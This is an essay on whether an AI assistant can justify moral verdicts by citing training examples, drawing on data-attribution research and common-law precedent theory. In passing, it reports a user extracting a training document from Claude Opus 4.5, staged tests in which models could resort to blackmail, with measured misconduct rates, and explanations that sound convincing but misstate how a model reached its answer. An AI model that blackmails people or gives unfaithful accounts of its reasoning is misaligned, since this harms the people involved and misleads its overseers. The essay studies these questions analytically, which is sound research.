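# Can citing training examples faithfully justify an AI's value judgments?

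## What it means to justify a value judgment by its training cases

A case-provenance explanation supports an AI model's value judgment by naming the training examples that the judgment came from. A value judgment here is any output that says or implies that something is right, wrong, better or worse. The idea borrows from law, where a court defends a ruling by citing earlier rulings. Researchers can now try this with language models because they have methods for estimating which training texts contributed to an output. Citing training examples this way involves claiming that the judgment came from them and implying that this origin gives somebody a reason to accept it.

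Suppose a user tells an AI assistant that their partner has grown distant and has left a phone unlocked on the table, and asks whether it would be all right to read the messages. The assistant answers that it would be wrong because the partner has not consented, and cites three conversations from its training data. In the first, a mother wants to read her teenage daughter's diary. In the second, a man has been opening his flatmate's letters. In the third, an office worker finds a colleague's email account open on a shared computer. Each conversation ends with advice not to read, and the assistant gives the same reason for all three, that the other person had not consented.

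Citing training cases to justify a value judgment seems reasonable, and a lawyer might argue from past judgments in much the same way. However, a judge can read a past judgment before ruling, while an ordinary language model has no store of training cases to look up. Some AI systems do keep a store of cases and consult it.

### How a training example ends up in a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. Training is the process of setting them. In pretraining, usually the longest stage, the model works through an enormous body of text and tries to predict each next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the standard measure of error for a text of $N$ tokens:

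$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The error is near zero when this probability is close to 1, and becomes very large as it approaches 0. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have lowered the error.

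If the diary conversation was in the data, it contributed to a few of these nudges. It slightly changed weights that every other text was changing too, so no particular weight holds the diary. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, trained their model Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on another 150 billion. The model has about eight billion weights, so it saw roughly 170 tokens of text per weight. Steerling-8B learns by filling in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one, but the same point applies.

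A model's weights can nevertheless preserve a text well enough for the model to reproduce it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to recite at length a document about its own values. The document was not in the model's prompt, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that it had been part of the training. The model generated the words from the same weights it uses for everything else, without opening a file. Reciting a text also does not prove that the text shaped a particular value judgment.

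Pretraining leaves a model able to continue almost any kind of writing, good or bad. Fine-tuning trains it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, often conversations that show how an assistant ought to answer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such set that is similar to the phone example. In these "difficult advice" conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The assistant replies with considered advice in keeping with Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long statement of the values the company wants Claude to have. Claude drafted both the users' questions and the answers, then rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view.

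Preference training works less directly. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person or another model judges which is better. Developers use many such judgments to train a separate reward model that scores answers, and the assistant then learns to produce answers that score well. TDWI (2026) describes a variant in which an AI judges the answers against written principles. The training case here is a comparison between two answers, and it is only loosely a precedent because it affects the assistant only through the reward model's scores.

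Training data attribution is the general name for methods that score training examples by their contribution to a model's behaviour. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, writes the general form as

$$\tau: \mathcal{D} \times \mathcal{D}_{ref} \times \Theta \to \mathbb{R}^N$$

The method $\tau$ takes the $N$ training examples in $\mathcal{D}$, some reference text in $\mathcal{D}_{ref}$ (here, the assistant's answer about the phone) and the model's weights from the set $\Theta$ of possible weights. It returns a score for each training example. The three examples with the highest scores could then serve as the citation.

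The number measures very different things in different methods. Influence functions estimate how the output would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less. Steerling-8B retrieves training text whose internal representation resembles that of the output. Madsen and colleagues label this feature "Similarity not causation" and do not claim that it measures influence, which would mean approximating what the model would have become after different training. A user who sees three cases under an answer can't tell which kind of number was used to select them. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any single approach may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

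### Faithful and plausible citations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that people often conflate, though an explanation can have either without the other. An explanation is plausible to the degree that humans find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

Suppose the assistant's three cases came from a search for similar conversations. Engineers then remove all three, retrain the model, and get the same verdict with the same confidence, because the model learned respect for private correspondence from thousands of novels and advice columns. The citation would then be plausible but unfaithful. Asking the assistant where its verdict came from would not settle the matter, since its answer would be more generated text. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution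 that Claude may be unsure whether its introspective reports match what is happening inside it. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that training a system on human-written explanations rewards plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness.

Now suppose the verdict was influenced most by a conversation about a copyright dispute, in which the assistant explained at length why the lack of permission mattered. A faithful citation would name that conversation, and the user would wonder what copyright has to do with a phone. Training on one kind of situation can change a model's behavior in a very different one. Kutasov and colleagues tested models in staged scenarios where the model had to act and could, for example, use blackmail. Training on about 3 million tokens of difficult-advice conversations reduced misconduct as much as training on 85 million tokens of examples built to resemble the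 tests. This result compares whole datasets and doesn't isolate the effect of any single conversation, but it gives reason to doubt that the examples most similar to a case are the ones that most influenced the model's response to it.

An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge wrongly takes for the program's real reasoning. Readers cannot catch this fault by reading more carefully. To show why, they imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, even though all its explanations would be false. Likewise, if a user finds the diary and the flatmate's letters persuasive, that is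 evidence about users, not about how the AI reached its judgment.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think that strict faithfulness is a "unicorn" and call for a graded measure. Madsen and colleagues offer one by building a tolerance into their definition. If an explanation implies that an intervention on the model would change its output by $\hat{\Delta}$, and the observed change is $\Delta$, the explanation meets the agreement requirement when $|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$ for a chosen tolerance $\xi$. They also require the intervention to be of a kind the model's training prepared it for, so that the observed change does not merely reflect the model's reaction to something unfamiliar. Their definition covers interventions on inputs and on internal concepts. For a training case, the natural counterpart would be to leave the case out, retrain the model and check whether the verdict shifts by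 about as much as the citation implied.

### Explaining a judgment and justifying it

Even a faithful citation could leave the user with no reason to accept the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which somebody acts. Its example is a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a sugar tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The husband's profits explain the tax but don't justify it, although the tax may well be a good idea because it reduces child obesity.

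Writers relate justification to explanation in different ways. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, quote a survey on which a justification shows why a decision is good, whether or not it does so by describing how the decision came about. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), writing on reason-giving in law, treats explanation as part of justification. The Chancellor's case is a good reason to keep the two separate, since it has a complete explanation but no justification.

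This is an old issue in AI. Many early expert systems, programs that worked from explicit rules, explained a decision by putting those rules into words. According to the historical review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), this proved inadequate, and developers began to add arguments for why the decision was right. Researchers claimed that these arguments helped adoption. The review also cautions that justification can turn into persuasion. This could easily happen with a list of favorable precedents.

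A user can check many factual answers without knowing how the model was trained. If an assistant says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, the user can look it up or test it. No comparable check will settle whether reading the messages is wrong. Anthropic describes metaethics and normative ethics as unresolved, so even the developer has no agreed set of answers. The user has to judge the verdict by the reasons for it, so it needs a justification.

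A justification should also include a causal explanation because the user will come back with other questions, such as whether to track the partner's location or check a child's phone. The argument from consent, if sound, supports this one verdict whatever went on inside the model, but the user also needs to know whether the same reason will count in later verdicts. *The Case Against Explainability* quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's observation that a person who gives a reason typically provides a rule broader than the decision itself. If lack of consent produced the verdict about the phone, the user has some ground for expecting it to count next time. If something else did, the stated reason is no guide to the assistant's later answers, however good the reason is. The University of Alabama at Birmingham reports a similar argument from a *Nature* paper by May and co-authors, who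 hold that evidence of moral competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses "moral competence" to mean the capacity to produce acceptable outputs for morally appropriate reasons, as opposed to moral performance, which is just producing them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. Because of this problem, successfully tracing a judgment back to the diary conversation might show only that the assistant had copied it. Courts regard following an earlier decision as a merit, but the assistant can claim the same merit only if it took the reason from the diary conversation rather than the phrasing.

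### Three conditions on a citation

These distinctions suggest a working test with three conditions, though it is not an established standard. The dependence condition is that the cited case influenced the judgment. The feature condition is that it did so through the feature named in the explanation. The authority condition is that the case deserves weight as a reason. A citation is faithful if it meets the first two conditions, but it justifies the judgment only if it meets all three.

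The flatmate's letters could fail on dependence if the conversation was in the training data and resembles the user's question, but the model would have said the same without it. But if a hundred conversations taught the same lesson, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though removing all hundred would change a good deal. A test that removes one case at a time would then find no influence from any of them.

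The diary conversation could change the verdict and still fail the feature condition. Perhaps it opens with "would it be wrong" and closes with a stern no, and the model learned to give that form of answer to that form of question. The daughter's lack of consent would then be a real feature of the case, but not its operative feature, the one through which it changed the judgment. The operative feature would be the wording, which is an incidental feature, meaning that it gives no reason for the verdict. One could test this by asking the assistant whether it would be wrong to read a message that the partner has asked the user to read aloud. If the assistant still says yes, its verdict probably did not depend on consent. In Knoks and Slavkovik's human example of the same failure, a person donates to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes, which has nothing to do with why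 the donation is right.

Some evidence suggests that the reasoning shown in an example can affect what a model learns. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant declining to misbehave, its misconduct rate in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses were more likely to discuss the assistant's ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3% in the best version. The assistant behaved properly in both sets of transcripts, but the responses may also have differed in length and tone, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasoning.

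Lawyers have names for the two things the feature condition is meant to separate. The binding reason, or *ratio decidendi*, is the part of a precedent's reasoning that later courts must follow, and lawyers have devised several tests for finding it. A passing remark, or *obiter dictum*, is a statement in a judgment that the decision did not depend on and that is not binding.

The conversation about the colleague's email could satisfy both the dependence condition and the feature condition and still fail on authority. Suppose the colleague had gone missing and the open inbox might have shown where they were, but the answer in the training data was still not to read it because the colleague hadn't consented. That would be a bad answer, and the verdict about the phone would gain no support from being based on it. A faithful citation would still be useful because the user could see the source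 and reject it.

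## How common law finds the binding reason in a precedent

Common law is law that courts have built up through their own decisions, and England, the United States and many other countries rely on it. Its lawyers have long worked on a problem much like the one the feature condition raises. A judgment may run to dozens of pages of facts, arguments and asides, and a later court has to decide which part it must follow.

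The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* divides a typical judgment into five parts: the facts, the disputed question of law, the reasoning on that question, the ruling that answers it, and the outcome, or which side won. Lawyers usually treat the ruling as the binding reason. But judges rarely mark out the ruling in their text, and even when they state it explicitly, later courts need not keep to the wording, so lawyers have to reconstruct it. A reader of the diary conversation has to do the same. The outcome is that the assistant tells the mother not to read the diary, but the ruling could be that parents should respect a teenager's privacy, or that nobody should read another person's writing without consent.

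### Would the decision have stood without it?

An old way to find the binding reason is to ask whether the court needed it to reach its decision. In *Precedent in English Law*, a lecture he gave as a UK Supreme Court judge, Leggatt (2024) quotes Chief Justice John Vaughan on this test. Vaughan wrote in 1672 that an opinion is only a "gratis dictum" if the court could have given the same judgment without it or while holding the opposite.

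In the 1890s the American law professor Eugene Wambaugh turned this idea into a procedure, often called the inversion test. The lawyer writes down the proposition of law that the case is supposed to establish, inserts a word that reverses its meaning, and asks whether a court that accepted the reversed proposition could have reached the same decision. If it could not, the case is authority for the original proposition; otherwise the proposition is a passing remark.

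In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had circulated leaflets against the military draft. Justice Holmes famously observed that free speech would not protect someone who falsely shouted fire in a theatre. Criminal Legal News classes this as dictum, a passing remark, because the Court would have ruled the same way without it. But omitting the remark differs from reversing it. A court that thought free speech did protect such a person might well have hesitated to uphold the conviction. The same difference arises with training examples, since engineers can delete a conversation or keep it and rewrite its verdict.

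Wambaugh's test fails when a court gives two reasons and either would have been enough. Suppose a judge dismisses a claim because the claimant sued too late and also because there was never a contract. Reversing either ruling alone would not change the outcome, because the other ground would still defeat the claim. The test therefore classes both grounds as passing remarks, which leaves the judgment with no binding reason.

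American courts have rejected this result. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Title Insurance* (1924) that when a court could rest its decision on either of two grounds and adopts both, neither is a passing remark. In *Woods v. Interstate Realty* (1949), it corrected a lower court on the same point. An earlier ruling had barred a man named Bullington from suing in a federal court in North Carolina, both because a previous suit had settled the matter and because the state had closed its own courts to such claims. The lower court treated the previous suit as the real basis of that ruling and dismissed the point about state courts as mere argument, but the Supreme Court gave both grounds full force.

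The hundred training conversations that all taught the same lesson are a larger case of $A \lor B$. Courts avoid this difficulty by reading the judgment to see which grounds the judge adopted. The only comparable document for a model's verdict is the model's own explanation, and the faithfulness of that explanation is what is in doubt.

Necessity is still the usual test. Tyler, writing in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, reports that in most jurisdictions an earlier statement of law binds only if it was necessary to the outcome. Rupert Cross and Jim Harris's textbook, which Leggatt quotes, uses a looser test, under which it is enough that the judge treated a rule, explicitly or implicitly, as a necessary step towards the conclusion. This test depends on what the judge thought was essential rather than on whether the outcome would have been different without the rule.

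### The facts the judge treated as material

Arthur Goodhart, an American jurist at Oxford, had taken a similar approach in 1930, but he looked to the facts of a case instead of its announced rule. *Ratio Decidendi* (Lücke, 1989) describes the problems with relying on the announced rule. Judges often state a principle too broadly, and later courts have to narrow it. Appeal judges may agree on a result but give rules for it that are hard to reconcile. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), the court found for the defendants in a single sentence without giving reasons, yet lawyers have debated for generations what the case established.

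For Goodhart, the binding reason in a case consists of the facts the judge treated as material and the decision the judge based on them. In *Hambrook v Stokes* (1925), a woman died of shock after seeing a car accident that endangered her child, and her husband recovered damages from the careless party. Goodhart asked whether it was material that she was the child's mother. On his view, if the judge treated that fact as immaterial, even by implication, the estate of an unrelated bystander could recover damages too.

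Goodhart's method has a weakness, because a judge can treat a fact as material without settling how to describe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with trust property, which a trustee holds for somebody else's benefit. A trustee wrongly gives the property away, and the court orders the recipient, who paid nothing, to return it. The lack of payment was material, but it can also be described as paying less than a reasonable price, or less than the beneficiary would have accepted. All three descriptions are true, and they give different answers when a later recipient has paid half of what the property is worth. Only the court's reasoning can favour one description over another, so lawyers who use Goodhart's method still have to rely on what the judge said.

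Lücke thinks Goodhart's theory is still the best available, and proposes to repair it by redefining two of its terms. "Facts" should mean the particular events of the case, which later courts compare with new events by analogy, and "material" should mean important for justifying the decision. No one then has to turn the events into a general class before using the precedent, but later courts have to judge how close a new case must be.

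Goodhart's method also gives an uncertain result for the diary conversation. In its answer, the assistant mentions consent but not the daughter's age. It may have treated her age as immaterial, or it may have assumed that a teenager has a stronger claim to privacy than a five-year-old.

### From a snail to any product

*Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) is the standard example of how widely descriptions can differ. May Donoghue fell ill after drinking ginger beer that a friend had bought for her in a café in Paisley, Scotland. The bottle was opaque and, she said, held a decomposing snail. She had no contract with the manufacturer, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled three to two that, on the facts she alleged, the manufacturer owed her a duty of care. Nobody ever established that there was a snail. As Lücke mentions, the trial that should have followed did not take place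 because one of the parties died.

The ginger beer was a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, and something that could injure people if its maker was careless. A rule about any of these would cover the case. Lord Atkin, who gave the leading speech, stated an even broader rule, that people must take reasonable care not to injure their neighbours, meaning anyone so closely affected by their acts that they ought to have that person in mind.

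Julius Stone, an Australian legal theorist, concluded that the idea that a case has one binding reason is an illusion. The number of possible binding reasons grows quickly because each fact can be described more or less generally. Suppose there are three descriptions of what did the harm (a dead snail, any harmful substance, any defect), the four just given for the thing sold, and three for the victim (someone for whom another person bought the product, any user of it, anyone the maker ought to have in mind). That gives $3 \times 4 \times 3 = 36$ rules, all of which fit the facts and the result.

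A second case, *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1935), narrows the choice of rules. Richard Grant, a doctor in Adelaide, bought woollen underwear and developed severe dermatitis from chemicals left in the wool during manufacture. The manufacturer pointed out that the ginger beer had been sealed in its bottle, while the underwear had not been sealed. The Privy Council in London, which heard appeals from Australia, held that the seal was not essential, but that the product had to reach its user with the same defect it had when it left the maker. Of the 36 rules, those limited to snails, drinks, consumables or gifts do not cover Grant's underwear, which leaves $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ that cover both cases. A court dealing with a badly built house would still have to choose among the eight.

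Stone welcomed this freedom and wrote of "leeways of choice" that let the law adapt. Jeremy Bentham, who wanted to replace the common law with a written code, had criticized this freedom. In a line that Lücke quotes, he summed up the doctrine as telling judges to obey a precedent unless it was "most evidently contrary to what you like."

The usual reply to Stone is that lawyers read the whole judgment, and its reasoning tends to support one level of generality over others. That is fair for *Grant*, where the earlier speeches gave the court good grounds for ignoring the seal. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that in some cases the level stays unclear and nobody can say precisely what the case decided. Stone's argument shows that the facts and the result alone don't determine the rule. This is less than he wanted to show, but it is still a serious problem for anyone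 who cites a case without stating the reason for its decision.

The assistant's three citations have the same strengths and weaknesses as *Donoghue* and *Grant* together. The diary alone would fit a rule about parents and children, but the flatmate's letters and the colleague's email rule that out as the common reason, so three cases identify the reason better than one. But all three involve both private material and a person who has not consented, so they don't establish whether the verdict depends on privacy, lack of consent, or both. A description as broad as "doing something without permission" would also fit all three, and it would cover the copyright dispute as well.

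### Distinguishing

A court can distinguish an earlier ruling, which means declining to follow it even though the new case clearly falls under it. Suppose a later recipient of trust property has also paid nothing, but has relied on the gift by using it as security for a loan. The court may rule that this recipient can keep the property. The formal limits are that the new ruling must keep all the factors in the old one and add to them, and that it must still support the result of the earlier case. This ruling does, because the earlier recipient had not relied on the gift and would still have to return it.

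Those limits do little to restrain a determined judge. Lower courts may distinguish decisions they cannot overrule, and they can always find some difference. Leggatt recalls that Lord Denning avoided following a decision he disliked by treating it as binding only in cases about the same kind of paint shop. Stevens (2018), in *Reasoning by Precedent*, imagines a parent who rewards one child for cleaning her room, punishes the other for the same thing, and claims to be consistent because one of them has a missing tooth. A difference has to be a good reason for a different result. If the user's partner had disappeared and the messages might show where they were, that would be a serious ground for distinguishing the diary conversation, but the make of the phone would not.

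### Precedents as rules, reasons or analogies

Theorists disagree about what a precedent must be for this practice to make sense. Larry Alexander holds that a precedent lays down a rule, which later courts apply much as they would a statute. This view readily explains how a precedent constrains a judge who would have preferred another result, but it makes it hard to see how distinguishing could be legitimate, since lower courts would be rewriting higher courts' rules whenever they did it.

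Joseph Raz replied that courts do have a power to revise earlier rules, but only by narrowing them and only if the narrower rule still justifies the earlier result. Leggatt accepts the logic of this but sees no reason why lower courts should have such a power, and he doubts that lawyers who distinguish a case think they are using one. According to Stevens, Alexander and his co-author Emily Sherwin admit that their account cannot explain distinguishing and would have courts stop doing it, because they think the rival accounts cannot show that precedent constrains anyone. Their position is consistent, but it proposes a different common law from the one courts practise.

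Grant Lamond, who takes a side in the dispute he describes in the Stanford entry, sees a precedent as a decision on the balance of reasons in a single case. Later courts must treat that decision as correct. They may distinguish it because of a new fact, but not because of a fact the earlier court already had before it, since that would imply that the earlier court weighed the fact wrongly.

A judge who thinks the precedent was wrong from the start poses a problem for Lamond. Such a judge believes the reasons never supported the earlier result, so any small difference seems like enough reason not to follow the precedent. Lamond answers that the judge must take the earlier result as right and ask whether the new fact makes a better case against it than the old facts did. If the trustee gave away a house this time instead of a painting, and nothing about houses bears on the matter, the judge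 has to follow the precedent. Alexander doubts that people can generally make such comparisons. They are hard, but judges already make them whenever they explain why a difference is or isn't important.

On the analogy view, a judge compares the two cases directly, without first extracting a rule. Some of the law grew this way. *The ever-developing common law* (Carr, 2026), a lecture by the Lady Chief Justice of England and Wales, quotes the judge Roger Toulson as saying that the law of negligence developed "by an incremental process rather than giant steps". Courts look at how far the decided cases have gone and whether there is an argument by analogy for going further. Toulson concluded that there was no such argument in the case he was deciding.

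Alexander and Sherwin object that any two cases are alike in countless ways, so the judge needs a way to tell which similarities matter. Stevens thinks that many defenders of analogy have no good answer. Lloyd Weinreb, for instance, appeals to intuitions formed by experience, but he doesn't explain why these should come from legal reasons and not from a judge's biases or moods. Her own, more modest defence is that both the rule account and the analogy account can meet the standard objections with some amendment, and that any realistic account leaves judges some discretion. Judges use that discretion better if they compare the cases closely, because the comparison brings out both the strongest argument for following the precedent and possible grounds for distinguishing it.

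The objection about relevance is stronger against a computer search for similar training examples than against a judge's analogy, since a judge can at least be asked to defend the analogy. The search may find conversations that resemble the question about the phone in topic, length and tone as well as in the lack of consent, and a similarity score does not distinguish between these resemblances.

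### Horty's model, worked on the phone case

The philosopher John Horty has turned Lamond's view into a formal model, and it shows exactly what a stated reason commits a later decision-maker to. Horty (2025), in *The Logic of Precedent*, aims to explain how earlier decisions can constrain later courts and still leave them room to deal with new situations. The model describes a case by its factors, which are features that count for one side or the other. Slightly simplified, a decided case is

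$$c = \langle X, R, s \rangle$$

where $X$ is the set of factors present, $s$ is the side that won, and $R$ is the reason for the decision, a set of factors in $X$ that favour $s$. Write $X^{\bar{s}}$ for the factors in $X$ that favour the losing side. The decision then ranks reasons against each other. For any set $W$ of factors favouring $s$ and any set $Z$ favouring the other side,

$$Z <_c W \quad \text{if and only if} \quad Z \subseteq X^{\bar{s}} \ \text{ and } \ R \subseteq W$$

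The stated reason, and any stronger reason that contains it, outranks every opposing consideration present in the case. A later decision is permissible if adding its ranking to the existing ones does not leave two reasons each outranking the other.

The assistant's verdict about the phone can serve as a precedent for later questions. Suppose the user suspects the distant partner of infidelity. This suspicion ($i$) counts in favour of reading the messages, while the lack of consent ($n$) and the privacy of the material ($p$) count against it. So $X = \{n, p, i\}$, and the outcome is "wrong".

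If the reason is "no consent", then $R = \{n\}$, and the precedent gives

$$\{i\} < \{n\} \quad \text{and} \quad \{i\} < \{n, p\}$$

A second user, also suspicious, asks about reading the partner's work rota, which hangs on the fridge for anyone to see. The partner has not agreed to the user reading it. The factors are $n$ and $i$, but not $p$. To say that the suspicion makes reading the rota permissible, the assistant would have to rank $\{n\} < \{i\}$, which contradicts the precedent. So it must say that reading the rota is wrong, which seems absurd.

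If the reason is "no consent and private", then $R = \{n, p\}$, and the precedent gives only

$$\{i\} < \{n, p\}$$

The assistant can now allow the user to read the rota, because that decision adds $\{n\} < \{i\}$ and the combined ranking $\{n\} < \{i\} < \{n, p\}$ is consistent. The assistant could also forbid this, since the precedent leaves the question open. The two readings have the same facts and the same verdict about the phone, and differ only in the reason.

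New factors can also change the result. In the table below, the partner's explicit refusal is a new factor against reading the messages, and serious danger to a missing partner is a new one in favour.

| Later case, with suspicion and no consent in each | Reason read as "no consent" | Reason read as "no consent and private" |
|---|---|---|
| Work rota on the fridge | Must be wrong | Open |
| Private messages, and the partner has refused permission | Must be wrong | Must be wrong |
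| Private messages, and the partner is missing and in danger | Open | Open |

The last row shows how distinguishing works in the model. The precedent ranked "no consent" above suspicion but did not rank it against danger, so the assistant may allow the user to read the messages. However, its reason must include the danger. Giving suspicion alone would contradict the precedent, even though the verdict is permissible.

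A shorter reason binds more widely, because more later cases contain it. If a reader takes all the factors on the winning side as the reason, here $\{n, p\}$, the precedent controls only cases at least as strong for that side as the original.

In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty proves that two apparently different models of precedent are equivalent. Courts modify earlier rules to fit new cases in one model and rank reasons in the other. Both permit the same decisions, so one could not tell from a record of outcomes which model a court was following. Horty prefers to describe courts as ranking reasons, and that model neatly explains why a judge may distinguish a precedent but may not reweigh it.

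This lets the user check the assistant's explanation without access to its weights. If the assistant says reading the messages is wrong because the partner has not consented, and then says the rota is fine, then, assuming it is consistent, lack of consent cannot have been its whole reason. Answers that fit the stated reason would prove less, since many other reasons might produce them. They also wouldn't show whether the assistant learned that reason from the diary conversation. Lawyers likewise can't tell from a ranking whether a precedent actually influenced a judge.

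The model also depends on a good deal of work done beforehand. It assumes that each factor always favours the same side, which is not obvious even here. An unlocked phone might suggest that the partner has nothing to hide, or that they trust the user not to look. Programs that argue from stored cases often need people to supply such factors. Stevens points out that Horty and his co-author Trevor Bench-Capon set aside the difficulty of interpreting a judgment, and begin once someone has sorted its contents into the reason for the decision and the considerations it outweighed. Stone's problem arises during that sorting. Whoever codes the diary conversation must decide whether the relevant factor is "private", "handwritten" or "belonging to a child", and every ranking the model derives will depend on that choice.

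## Whether a training example has a precedent's authority

Horty's model determines what a precedent commits a later court to, but assumes that the court must follow it. A judge who agrees with the earlier decision would have decided the same way anyway, so the difficulty arises when a judge thinks it was wrong. *Reason and Precedent in the Law* presents this as a paradox. Following precedent means accepting another judge's idea in place of one's own, which looks irrational, yet judges do it all the time and do not seem irrational. The authority condition raises the same problem for the assistant. A user who thinks the mother should have read the diary will want to know why that conversation should have any authority.

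The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who doubts an earlier decision can just reconsider it, while institutions often let past decisions constrain them whether or not they still agree. An assistant that advises millions of people is closer to an institution than to a friend giving advice, so it is fair to try comparing it with a court. But courts have particular reasons for following precedent, and those reasons may not apply to training examples.

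### Why judges follow decisions they disagree with

The Stanford entry separates theoretical authority from practical authority. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which the court made it, such as the quality of the judges and the time they had, give good reason to believe it is correct. It has practical authority if it partly makes the law, so that later courts must apply it because the earlier court decided it. In the French law of civil wrongs, lawyers regularly cite earlier cases to the court, but the judgment does not mention them and must cite at least one of five short articles of the Civil Code. Common-law courts give precedents practical authority. Schauer, in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, stresses that this authority distinguishes precedent from analogy, because a precedent binds even a judge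 who disagrees with it.

Equal treatment is the most familiar reason for following precedent, but it is weaker than it looks, because fairness does not require a court to repeat a mistake that made an earlier litigant lose. The argument is strongest where the law left more than one acceptable answer. For example, when an innocent person buys stolen goods, some legal systems let the buyer keep them and others return them to the owner. A court that has picked one answer should give it to the next buyer too. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* adds that courts rarely face exactly the same question twice, and puts more weight on stability and predictability than on equal treatment.

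Another argument for following precedent is that people rely on past decisions when they make plans. According to the Stanford entry, this argument is circular, because people are entitled to expect a court to follow its earlier decisions only if it already has a practice of doing so, or some other reason to. A stationery supplier that gets an order in January may hope for another in June, but the customer has not set a precedent. Predictability is still a reason to follow precedent. If people can work out from past cases how a court is likely to rule, they can keep within the law, and that benefit may justify accepting some wrong decisions.

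A precedent's authority also depends on the court's standing. A legal system gives certain courts the power to settle disputes, and lower courts must follow higher ones. Higher courts may also be right more often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* mention that appeal judges tend to be more experienced, sit in larger groups and can pool their judgement, and have time to consider the matter.

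Finally, courts publish their reasons, so people can identify the bad ones and are free to disagree. A higher court can overrule the decision, a legislature can change the law, and a later court can refuse to extend a poor reason to new cases. For example, the common law long held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. By the twentieth century, lawyers increasingly saw the rule as archaic and objectionable, and nobody suggested extending it to unmarried couples who lived together.

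### Training data as precedent

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that judging has the same structure as AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human values. A judge finds patterns in past cases and extends them to a new one, and a model does the same with its training text and a new prompt. Precedent in law and training data in AI are both what he calls "the guiding hand of the past." Pretraining supplies a general background of language and concepts, and fine-tuning works like the precedents that bear directly on a case.

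Past cases often leave several answers open, so Caputo turns to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In Dworkin's account, a judge first finds the interpretations that fit earlier decisions, then chooses the one that gives the law its best moral justification. Caputo matches the first step to pretraining and the second to training on written principles.

Caputo admits that the match between Dworkin's judge and a language model is loose. Dworkin's judge rejects an interpretation that states no plausible principle of justice, even if it fits the cases. Developers leave some objectionable text out of pretraining, but the model applies no moral test of its own to the rest. Caputo also calls these models "majoritarian machines" because their answers tend to reflect the predominant view in the data. A court, by contrast, would count many copies of a bad judgment as a single precedent.

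Caputo makes a good case that the past guides both judges and models, but it guides them in different ways. A judge ought to follow precedent, and if she doesn't, an appeal court can correct her. If the assistant's answer departs from the diary conversation, the assistant hasn't disobeyed anything, because its weights have only produced a different answer. Caputo himself says precedent gets its special character from its power to bind later decision-makers, and training data affects a model without having that power. The likeness may be close enough for his aim of helping developers align models, but it isn't close enough to give a user a justification.

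In a shorter paper, *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), Caputo approaches the subject through legal positivism, the view that law is whatever a society's recognised lawmakers have laid down. The positivist H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a park. It plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers an ambulance, or a military truck that the town wants to mount as a memorial. Each decision on a doubtful case makes the rule's meaning a little more definite. Cass Sunstein goes further and treats the cases themselves as the core of the law. People with incompatible philosophies can often agree on the right result in a particular case, which he calls an "incompletely theorized agreement".

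Caputo proposes using both ideas to align models for people who disagree about values. People would choose a principle such as fairness, a model would generate examples of it, and people would mark the examples that matched what they meant. Researchers could then look for cases where people who chose different principles gave the same answer.

This is a convincing account of how cases make a vague principle definite. "Respect privacy" gives little guidance about an unlocked phone until somebody has decided a few cases. But Hart's cases have authority because a recognised lawmaker made the rule and it is the courts' job to apply it. Caputo acknowledges that somebody would still have to settle how far different decisions become precedents and outweigh others. Until then, the examples people mark are useful information about what those people mean, but they have no authority over anybody who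 means something else.

The assistant's citation also has a problem when people agree on a verdict for different reasons. Suppose one person objects to reading the diary because the daughter has not consented, and another because it would destroy her trust in her mother. Their agreement supports the verdict about the diary, but not the claim that lack of consent was the reason for it. Sunstein expects people to agree on a narrow explanation as well as a result, and where they do, this problem doesn't arise.

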